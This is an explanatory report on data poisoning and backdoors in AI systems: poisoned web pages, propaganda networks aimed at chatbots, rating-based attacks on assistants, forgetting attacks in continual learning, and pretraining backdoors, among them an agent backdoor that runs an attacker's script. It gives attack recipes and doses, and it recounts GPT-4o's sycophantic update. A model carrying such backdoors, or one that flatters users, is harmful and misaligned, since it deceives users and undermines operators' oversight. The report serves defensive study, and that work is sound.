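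Graf and colleagues did not post comments on real websites, so they could not measure how many spam blockers and moderators would remove before a crawler arrived. The 0.13% figure is therefore probably too high for careless spam. The filtering rates come from a single open pipeline, and a company that filters more strictly or strips out comments would admit fewer poisoned ones. They note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, but an attacker could poison that much only by commenting on every page that allows comments.

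### Poison Fountain and other protest campaigns

Some people are openly trying to contaminate training data. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, offers website owners links to a stream of damaged data. Owners can hide these links in their pages for AI crawlers to find. An anonymous member told The Register that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the people involved work for major US AI companies. According to Futurism, the project's website describes machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and says the project aims to damage it.

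It is documented that the project exists and publishes such material, but it is unclear how many sites joined, and there is no known measurement of an effect on any model. Since the aim is general degradation, the result would depend on what share of a developer's code data the material made up after filtering.

Other stunts have visibly changed AI answers, but through web search rather than training. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature told users that President Trump had died of rabies. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) traced the error partly to a Reddit forum whose members invent stories for AI systems to pick up, and partly to the software garbling its sources as it combined them. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a reporter who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists and found chatbots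 repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, that is too fast for training, so the ranking, like the bicycle helmet page, reached the chatbots' answers without changing their weights.

### The Pravda network

The best-documented large operation is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French agency Viginum exposed 193 of the sites in February 2024, and Ridl attributes them to TigerWeb, a company based in Crimea. The sites carry almost no original material, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) described them as copying from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and the German site alone published over 800,000 in three years, according to an analysis by the broadcaster NDR that Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako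 potrava pro chatboty* reports.

Hardly anyone reads these articles, which led the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, to suggest in 2025 that the network writes them for machines, a practice it called "LLM grooming". Its researchers claimed only a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The evidence of intent is circumstantial, and without intent this is ordinary propaganda that crawlers happen to collect, not data poisoning.

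The articles have reached Common Crawl, a major source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the network's English site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each Common Crawl release contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. They could still affect a model's answers to questions that few other sites cover.

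A page can be in Common Crawl's archive without ending up in a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it would continue with the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages, though a model may fail to recite text it trained on. The test was inconclusive about Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that Pravda material "will almost certainly" skew future models.

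A site's design can matter as much as the volume it publishes. DFRLab also looked for Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites, and found no article text in the archived pages it checked, because scripts load the articles after the page opens. Advertisements are missing from the archive for the same reason. Press releases on the sites load without scripts, so they were archived, and Llama reproduced one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary almost word for word. Developers can also exclude such material deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered Russian-language web text to remove state propaganda, citing the Pravda network as a reason.

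#### Citations by chatbots

Chatbots with web search cite the Pravda network, but estimates of how often vary widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. A month later, the peer-reviewed audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was disputed. The audit criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

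Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Nearly all the Pravda citations in the audit followed questions about details that reputable outlets had not covered, a gap researchers call a *data void*. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose such topics and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. When NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence asked about elections in Latvia and Sweden, the network barely appeared. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that only 44 of the study's 4,531 citations of sources linked to hostile states were to Pravda. Established outlets such as Sputnik and the Russian foreign ministry's website were cited far more often.

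The audit treats data voids and deliberate manipulation as competing explanations, but both can be true, because a propagandist who wants to reach chatbots would do best to publish on subjects nobody else covers. Either way, the findings are mainly about search, so an operator can prevent the citations by blocking the sites, without retraining a model.

#### State media and an effect through training

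The strongest evidence that propaganda changes models through training comes from ordinary state media, not from Pravda. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched text from media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. The researchers then continued pretraining a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese.

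This shows that the text can shift a model, but the experiment used a higher concentration of it than a model would get from a mixed web crawl. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. In 75% of comparisons, human raters judged the Chinese answer to a question about China's leaders and institutions more favourable than the English answer to the same question. The commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media, and Solomon Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models do so substantially more often. The difference between languages could have other causes, such as a more favourable tone in Chinese writing generally. In any case, the Chinese media wrote mostly for human readers, so their influence on models is not data poisoning by this report's definition.

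The balance of a dataset can also shift when some publishers block crawlers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined state-funded and state-run media in FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Outlets that were under government editorial control in 2025 supplied 39% of the English pages from these media in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise, from about 60%, began in late 2024, as many independent broadcasters blocked crawlers and their page counts fell several-fold. All state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The share is much larger in languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur, more than half of them from government-controlled outlets.

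## Poisoning systems that retrain on their users' data

A system that retrains on its users' data gives an attacker quicker feedback and more chances than a web crawl, where someone who plants a false page may wait months to find out whether it affected a model. The attacker can submit examples, watch how the next version behaves, and adjust. If the operator discards one batch, the attacker can send another. Changes too small to notice in a single update can add up over many. Each update can also overwrite part of what the model learned before, so poison in new data can damage older abilities.

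### Spam filters

Spam filters have retrained on users' reports for over twenty years, and attackers have tried to exploit this. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" so that Gmail's filter would learn to let similar ones through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any worked. Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one classifier would not necessarily have put more spam in inboxes.

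Those spammers needed accounts whose reports Google would count. The attack on SpamBayes described earlier doesn't need such accounts, because the victim labels the attacker's spam correctly. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues considered an organisation that retrains the filter every week on all its staff's mail. They added messages containing tens of thousands of common words to a training set of 10,000 emails. After 101 such messages, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have been better off without it. Those messages made up only 1% of the training set but a far larger share of its words. At 2%, the messages built from one word list contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

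A narrower version of the attack blocks a single email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. In one test, Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

Repeated retraining helps the Gmail spammers more than the rival bidder, because a spammer can open a Gmail account, send it test messages and see which ones get through. The bidder cannot see the victim's inbox and may never know whether the email arrived.

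### Microsoft's Tay

There is little evidence that the chatbot Tay learned anything from its attackers, though it is often cited as an example of data poisoning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016 and took it offline that evening, after it had posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. In a statement quoted by Ingram (2016), Microsoft called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns", some of its responses were inappropriate. A case study from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes a stronger claim, as reposted by PromptRiskDB: users skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated their language unprompted to innocent people.

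In a 2016 post on the blog Exploring Possibility Space, Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day from tweets and forum posts. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, began trying to provoke Tay at about 11 in the morning, without much method. Shortly before 5 p.m., a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later. Thomas first wrote that Tay had absorbed the copied text and reused it in other conversations, but soon withdrew the claim after finding no example.

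Some of Tay's offensive messages were not responses to the "repeat after me" command. In one, Tay connected the comedian Ricky Gervais's atheism with Hitler, which Thomas attributed to Tay clumsily recombining text it already had. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* agrees with Thomas that the command was a leftover rule that Microsoft should have removed before release. Thomas had no access to Tay's code, and Microsoft's statement does not make clear whether Tay changed during its few hours online. The worst messages were probably repetition, which requires no change to the training data and is more like prompt injection than poisoning.

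Thomas quotes a developer who described a clearer case, though nobody has verified it. The developer's small chatbot turned racist a day or two after launch and, judging by the logs, one abusive user was responsible. Months later the chatbot had improved but still made occasional racist remarks.

### Poisoning a language model with ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that users can poison an assistant trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by controlling only their prompts and ratings. Users do not write the answers they rate, which makes this training look safer than training a filter on any email that arrives.

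The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when it picks the false one. Training on these ratings makes the false statement more likely. In the main experiment, the false statement was about an invented African animal called a wag. A stronger version of the attack adds a question ordinary users would ask, such as what a wag is, so that the model associates the false answer with that question as well as with the random choice.

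The random choice matters because the attacker needs an answer that the model sometimes gives but does not already prefer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gives the false one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is an adjustable number. Rewarding the false answer moves $\theta$ along the gradient of $\ln p$, which is $1-p$. The attacker can reward it only when it appears, which happens with probability $p$, so the average push per attempt is

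$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is zero if the model never gives the false answer, because there is nothing to reward, and zero if it always does, because the probability cannot rise further. It is greatest at $p = 0.5$, and real models come fairly close to that. When Hillel and colleagues tried the method, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

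The researchers then trained Zephyr on 2,000 simulated ratings, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from a public dataset. They used KTO, which raises the probability of answers with a thumbs up, lowers it for answers with a thumbs down, and limits how far the model moves from its starting point. To find an upper bound, they also tested a privileged attacker who could write false answers directly into the training data.

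| Attacker and false content | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged attacker, invented animal | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary user, invented animal, random choice only | 51% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| Ordinary user, invented animal, question added | 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| Ordinary user, false financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Ordinary user, insecure code | 53% | 60% |

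The percentages are the share of answers in which the model chose or produced the attacker's content. In the code test, the attacker wanted the model to write programs that skip a security check when connecting to a website, which would let someone intercept the data.

The open-ended column matters more in practice, since people rarely offer an assistant two answers to pick from. At the standard size, only the code attack worked on open-ended questions. The invented animal and financial news attacks failed even with 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, 16% of open-ended answers contained the false content. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already does, such as writing a familiar but insecure line of code, than to override what it knows.

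The training method also matters a lot. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the figures were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%.

None of the attacks noticeably harmed the model's general ability, so ordinary tests would have missed the change, as with a backdoor. On TinyMMLU, a short version of the MMLU test, the privileged attack that planted a claim about the invented animal lowered the score from 63.2% to 62.9%. Scores stayed around 60% when an ordinary user planted the same claim, and rose by about two points after the financial news attack.

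#### Could one user supply enough ratings?

One person could submit 200 ratings, or 10% of 2,000, in a few days. But 10% of a million ratings would be 100,000, and that many from one account would be easy to notice. The main experiment therefore does not show that one user could poison a large service that trained on a million ratings.

Hillel and colleagues have better evidence from a separate test, in which they mixed 100 poisoned ratings about financial news with 10,000 clean ones. The model still chose the false news 73% of the time in multiple choice, compared with 34% without poison. They conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. They attribute this to the poisoned ratings all pushing the model the same way, while ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and do not cancel the poison. If this also held for a million ratings, one person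 could supply the 100 needed, but they tested only a hundredth of that much clean data. The next section covers count versus share for other kinds of poison.

The subject of the false claim probably matters too. The clean ratings came from a general collection, but many users of a real service would ask about the stock market and reward correct answers, so an attacker would do better with a subject that nobody else asks about.

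A service can also limit how much one account contributes. Bursztein recommends capping examples per user, or giving less weight to each further report from the same person. Attackers would then need many accounts or helpers, but online groups have organised on this scale before. In 2017, according to Bursztein, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to try to lower its ranking in app stores. It is unclear whether anyone has tried to plant a false claim in a commercial assistant this way. Hillel and colleagues trained only open models, and commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test.

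### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Ratings can also distort a model when nobody is attacking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

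OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several reward signals that scored the model's answers during post-training. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

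Adding a new signal, such as user ratings, can reverse a model's preference between two answers. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If user ratings are added to the main score with a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, at 1.08 to 0.98. If the weight rises to 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.25 to 1.20.

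OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. The same update changed how the model used memory and included fresher data, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The update did well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial was a poor substitute for such a test because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials go well.

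The users were only saying which answers they liked, so this was not data poisoning, but it confirms that ordinary users' ratings can influence how an assistant behaves for everyone. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, so someone poisoning the ratings could have had several attempts. It is unclear how quickly poisoned ratings could take effect today, because the companies do not report in their 2026 training summaries how often they make such updates.

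### Contamination that returns in the next round

A poisoned model can help to poison its successor, because its answers can return as training data. The following is an illustration, not a model of any real system. Let $b(t)$ be the contaminated share of the training data in round $t$, $s$ the share of new data that reproduces the model's output, and $\rho$ the share that is fresh poison. If the model's output is contaminated to the same extent as the data it learned from, then

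$$b(t+1) = s\,b(t) + \rho$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1\%$, and no contamination at the start, the share grows as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated share | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

It levels off when one round adds as much contamination as clean data displaces. Setting $b(t+1) = b(t) = b^*$ gives

$$b^* = \frac{\rho}{1-s} = \frac{0.01}{0.2} = 5\%$$

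The attacker supplies at most 1% of the data in each round, but the contaminated share approaches 5%. If the attacker then stops, the share falls by a fifth each round and is still about 0.5% after ten rounds.

The result depends heavily on what happens to the model's output before it returns. Suppose contaminated answers are $k$ times as likely as clean ones to enter the new data. For small shares, the equation becomes roughly

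$$b(t+1) = k\,s\,b(t) + \rho$$

A filter that catches half the contaminated answers makes $k = 0.5$, and the share settles at about 1.7%. If users reward contaminated answers and $k = 1.2$, the equation gives 25%, though it is only approximate at such a high share. At $k = 1.25$, $ks$ equals 1 and the share never settles. Contamination grows every round and does not fade when the attacker stops. Flattery could spread this way without an attacker if users consistently preferred flattering answers and developers kept training on them.

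In practice, $s$ probably varies widely. It could be high for a spam filter that trains on its own decisions, and would be low for a developer that relies mostly on text written by people.

### Small changes that pass every check

An operator who compares each new version only with the last one can miss a slow attack. Suppose a company rejects a new version of its spam filter if the error rate is more than 1 percentage point higher than the current version's. If an attacker raises the error rate by 0.5 points per release, every version will pass this check. After 20 releases, an error rate that started at 5% will have reached 15%.

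A stricter limit would help only if the company could measure such small changes. If it tests each version on a fresh sample of 10,000 messages and about 5% are errors, the difference between two versions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

A rise of 0.5 points is therefore hard to tell from chance, and a limit of 0.3 points would block many harmless releases.

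Bursztein recommends comparing each version with the previous one and also keeping a "golden" dataset, a fixed collection of attacks and normal messages that every version must classify correctly. If the company in the example also compared each release's error rate with the original, it would stop the third release, when the total rise reached 1.5 points. However, a fixed test set gradually stops resembling current mail. It also detects changes only in the kinds of message it contains, so an attacker could get one company's bids blocked without changing any test result.

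### Attacks that make a model forget

Some systems train each update only on new data, because keeping the old data would cost too much or breach privacy rules. Researchers call this *continual learning* and call each batch of new data a *task*. The main difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task changes weights that older abilities depend on.

*Regularisation* is one common remedy. When the model learns a new task, the training procedure adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old ones:

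$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $I_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ was to earlier tasks, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training keeps the weights near their old values. A large $\lambda$ protects old abilities but makes new ones harder to learn.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, used this arrangement to damage a chosen ability. Their model learned to read handwritten digits in five tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They added calculated noise to the images in the fifth task to reduce the model's accuracy on the first. Under a well-known form of regularisation called EWC, accuracy on the first task fell from 90% to 60%, while accuracy on the fifth stayed at about 96%. Random noise reduced accuracy on the first task only to 87%. An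 operator who no longer had the old images and tested only the newest task would have missed the damage. The attacker had the advantage of access to the model and the data from every task. Results on another version of the digits were weaker and less consistent.

In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) made models forget earlier tasks using correctly labelled images. They started from a cruder attack that adds old examples with wrong labels to a new task's training data. They then used gradient matching, as in Winter Soldier, to alter images from the new task slightly so that training on them had much the same effect. The poisoned images can make up as little as about 1% of the new task's data.

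An attacker with much less information can still do harm. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. The model learned ten kinds of object over five tasks, two kinds per task. In the third task, the attack applied a standard image distortion to every picture of one kind, so the model could tell the two apart by the distortion alone. This lowered accuracy at the end of training from 62.3% to 43.8% on the objects learned earlier, and from 63.9% to 50.2% on those learned later.

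In a model trained on all ten objects together, the same distorted pictures did not harm performance on the other eight, because clean examples of those objects were present throughout training and kept the relevant weights in place. Large assistants whose developers combine old and new data should therefore be less exposed to this kind of poisoning than systems that train on new data alone.

The attack required distorting nearly all the pictures of the chosen object, and distorting only 80% was much less effective. But someone who supplies a whole batch can distort them all, and the usual check will miss it. Operators normally set aside part of each new batch for testing, so if the whole batch is poisoned, the test pictures contain the same distortion and the model appears to do well.

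Changing the strength of regularisation shifts the damage between tasks but does not prevent it. When Pawlak and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 in another experiment, the relative loss of accuracy grew from 3.1% to 7.1% on earlier tasks and shrank from 12.6% to 7.4% on later ones.

They also proposed a defence that saves the model before each task and restores it if the weights appear to have changed suspiciously. It detected 80% of attacks that distorted every object in a task and 60% of those that distorted half of them. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2% respectively, but 92% of the test tasks were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 92% accurate. The figures imply that the defence also rejected roughly 7% to 12% of clean tasks.

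### How often an attacker has to strike

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when regularisation can protect a model that never stops learning. Their central argument needs only one weight. Suppose the model is trying to learn a fixed number $w^*$. In each round it receives a measurement and moves part of the way towards it:

$$w_t = c_t\,w_{t-1} + (1-c_t)(w^* + \Delta)$$

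The attacker adds the same error $\Delta$ to every measurement, and $c_t$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly regularisation holds on to the old value. (Ordinary measurement noise averages out to zero here.) Writing $m_t = w_t - w^*$ for the model's error and subtracting $\Delta$ from both sides gives

$$m_t - \Delta = c_t\,(m_{t-1} - \Delta)$$

and after $T$ rounds

$$m_T = \Delta + (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T)(m_0 - \Delta)$$

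If the product $c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T$ shrinks to zero, the model's error approaches $\Delta$, as the attacker wants. Otherwise, the model never fully corrects its initial error $m_0$, even when nobody attacks. Regularisation cannot solve this because a learner that changes enough to correct its initial error also adopts the attacker's error.

It is different if the attacker strikes only a few times. Setting $c_t = (t-1)/t$ makes $w_t$ the plain average of all measurements so far. An attacker who poisons $K$ of the $T$ rounds then shifts the result by

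$$\frac{K}{T}\,\Delta$$

Ten poisoned rounds shift it by $0.1\Delta$ after 100 rounds but only $0.01\Delta$ after 1,000. If the attacker keeps poisoning one round in ten, the shift stays at $0.1\Delta$ however long training continues.

Hu and Duan call an attack *frequent* if the number of poisoned rounds grows in proportion to the total number of rounds, $T$, and *infrequent* if it stays below a fixed limit. They also distinguish errors that push in a consistent direction from random errors that average to zero. An attack is *unbounded* if its permitted size grows at least as fast as $T$.

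| Attack | Can regularisation guarantee recovery? |
|---|---|
| Frequent, in a consistent direction, any size | No |
| Frequent, averaging zero, unbounded | No |
| Infrequent, any direction or size | Yes, with a check that rejects suspicious updates |
| Frequent, averaging zero, bounded | Yes, and regularisation designed for the attack speeds it up |

Averaging over $T$ rounds divides the variance of random errors by $T$, so these errors keep the model from settling on the right answer only if their variance grows at least as fast as $T$.

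An infrequent attack may still be very large, so the operator has to detect it. A sudden jump in the weights could come from poison or from clean data correcting an already poisoned model. Hu and Duan propose a check that compares the last two updates and removes the influence of everything before them. If the result is unusually large, the operator discards both updates, even though one of them may have been clean.

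In a test on an image classifier that learned from 100 batches, ten of them poisoned at random, the check flagged every attack, even though accuracy stayed fairly stable and gave no clear warning. The check is useless if nearly every batch is poisoned, because the operator would have to discard everything.

A method that keeps some old examples and mixes them into each update coped better than EWC with occasional attacks that pushed the model in a consistent direction, because the clean examples pulled it back. It did worse than EWC when the attacker frequently added random errors.

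The proofs of recovery cover linear regression, and the theory assumes an attacker who knows both the model's current weights and its new data. The negative results hold for regularisation alone, so they do not rule out a defence that uses trusted outside data, such as Bursztein's golden test set. (A later section on defences covers certified limits on the damage from online poisoning.) A weak attack that continues through every update may be more dangerous to an operator than a strong one that happens once.

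## How much poison is needed and whether later training removes it

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one simple backdoor in every language model they tested, and that the poison's share of the pretraining data hardly mattered. Before 2025, researchers usually described the amount an attacker needs as a share of that data, which would make large models harder to attack, because ten times as much text would need ten times as much poison. The planted behaviour also has to survive post-training, and experiments have produced different results on how often it does.

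### A share of the data or a number of documents

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 604 million to 7 billion weights. They planted one of four behaviours in each model. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or get a factual comparison wrong. The gibberish backdoor still worked when the researchers reduced the poison to 0.001% of the data.

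They argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data through Wikipedia alone, which supplied 4.3% of the data for the open models they copied. But their calculation treats Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could alter, not as the chance that a single edit succeeds. Wikipedia also makes up a far smaller share of newer datasets such as Dolma 3.

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so a given share of poisoned data was always the same amount of text. Their experiment therefore could not show whether the share or the amount mattered.

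Souly and colleagues separated them by giving larger models more data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier work had found efficient. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran each test three times, for 72 models in all.

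A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The average length was 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents made up this share of the largest dataset:

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-weight model's standard 12 billion training tokens, a share about 22 times as large. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents.

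The researchers measured success by giving each model the openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of what it wrote next. Gibberish has high perplexity, and they treated a rise of 50 as a visible breakdown. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

Gibberish output is a convenient test because researchers can measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. It is also a crude behaviour, and the main experiment stopped before post-training. Developers of large commercial assistants train on far more text than the 260 billion tokens used here, so applying the figure of 250 poisoned documents to their models is an extrapolation.

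### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

The toy spam filter with a rare marker shows how the number of poisoned messages could matter more than their share of the training data. Its score is $f = wx + vz + b$, where $v$ is the weight on the marker. Clean messages never change $v$ because none of them contains the marker.

Suppose the filter learns by gradient steps, and clean mail holds $w$ at 0.5 and $b$ at 0. The attacker sends spam with $x = 2$ and the marker, labelled legitimate. The filter scores it $1 + v$ when the label calls for −1, so the gradient for $v$ is $2 + v$. If each poisoned message moves $v$ by a small fraction $\alpha$ of that gradient, then starting from zero, after $N$ messages

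$$v = -2 + 2(1-\alpha)^N$$

Marked spam gets through once $1 + v$ is negative, which requires $(1-\alpha)^N < \tfrac{1}{2}$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this takes 69 poisoned messages, whether the filter also trains on a thousand clean messages or a billion. Doubling $\alpha$, which rises with the learning rate, reduces this to 35.

In a real network, the trigger shares weights with ordinary text, so clean data can interfere with the attack. Even so, dataset size had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. (*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further, usually on a small dataset.) The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German in response to a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Raising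 the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

For another backdoor, which made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, they fitted a formula for the attack success rate with $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Setting this to 80% and solving for $\beta$ gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The number grows only as the logarithm of a logarithm. A computer search selected the formula from many candidates, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

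Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists still answered in English. The researchers then added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With this larger dataset, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

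Their explanation is that the clean lists show the model what to associate with German. Let $a$ be how much the task of listing numbers favours German, and $c$ how much the name does. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they require only that

$$a + c \approx 1$$

and training can satisfy this by raising $a$. The clean lists require $a \approx 0$, which forces $c$ towards 1.

The transfer of German through lists of numbers is unusual because it depends on both models starting from the same weights. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in an ordinary image classifier with mislabelled digits. Clean examples that closely resembled the poison had the strongest effect. Unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor, so most of a general web crawl probably would not help an attacker in this way.

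### An agent backdoor that survives post-training

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that is more useful to an attacker than one that produces gibberish. It makes an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The poison was only in the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into command-line agents in three stages of training on clean data. The models first imitated about 144,000 worked examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers to safety questions, and finally practised on 200 command-line tasks that software could check.

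The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. A *rare string* does not occur in normal text, so the attacker must get it in front of the agent, for instance in a support ticket. An *ordinary string* can appear without the attacker's help. The one they tested was a file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee of that company might type.

With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the agents behaved as follows after all three stages:

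| Model | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Each figure is the share of prompts for which the model produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs, with the range in brackets. On a single attempt, the 4-billion-weight model did so 50.9% of the time with the ordinary string and 1.8% with the rare one. The 32-attempt figures are more relevant to an attacker who can reach many users and needs only one success, while the single-attempt figures are closer to the risk for one user making one request.

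The 32 attempts are far from independent. In one run with the rare string, the success rate on a single attempt was about 4%. If every prompt had carried the same risk, the chance of at least one success in 32 would have been

$$1 - 0.96^{32} \approx 73\%$$

but the measured figure was 20%. A minority of prompts therefore accounted for most of the successes, and repeating a resistant prompt gains the attacker little.

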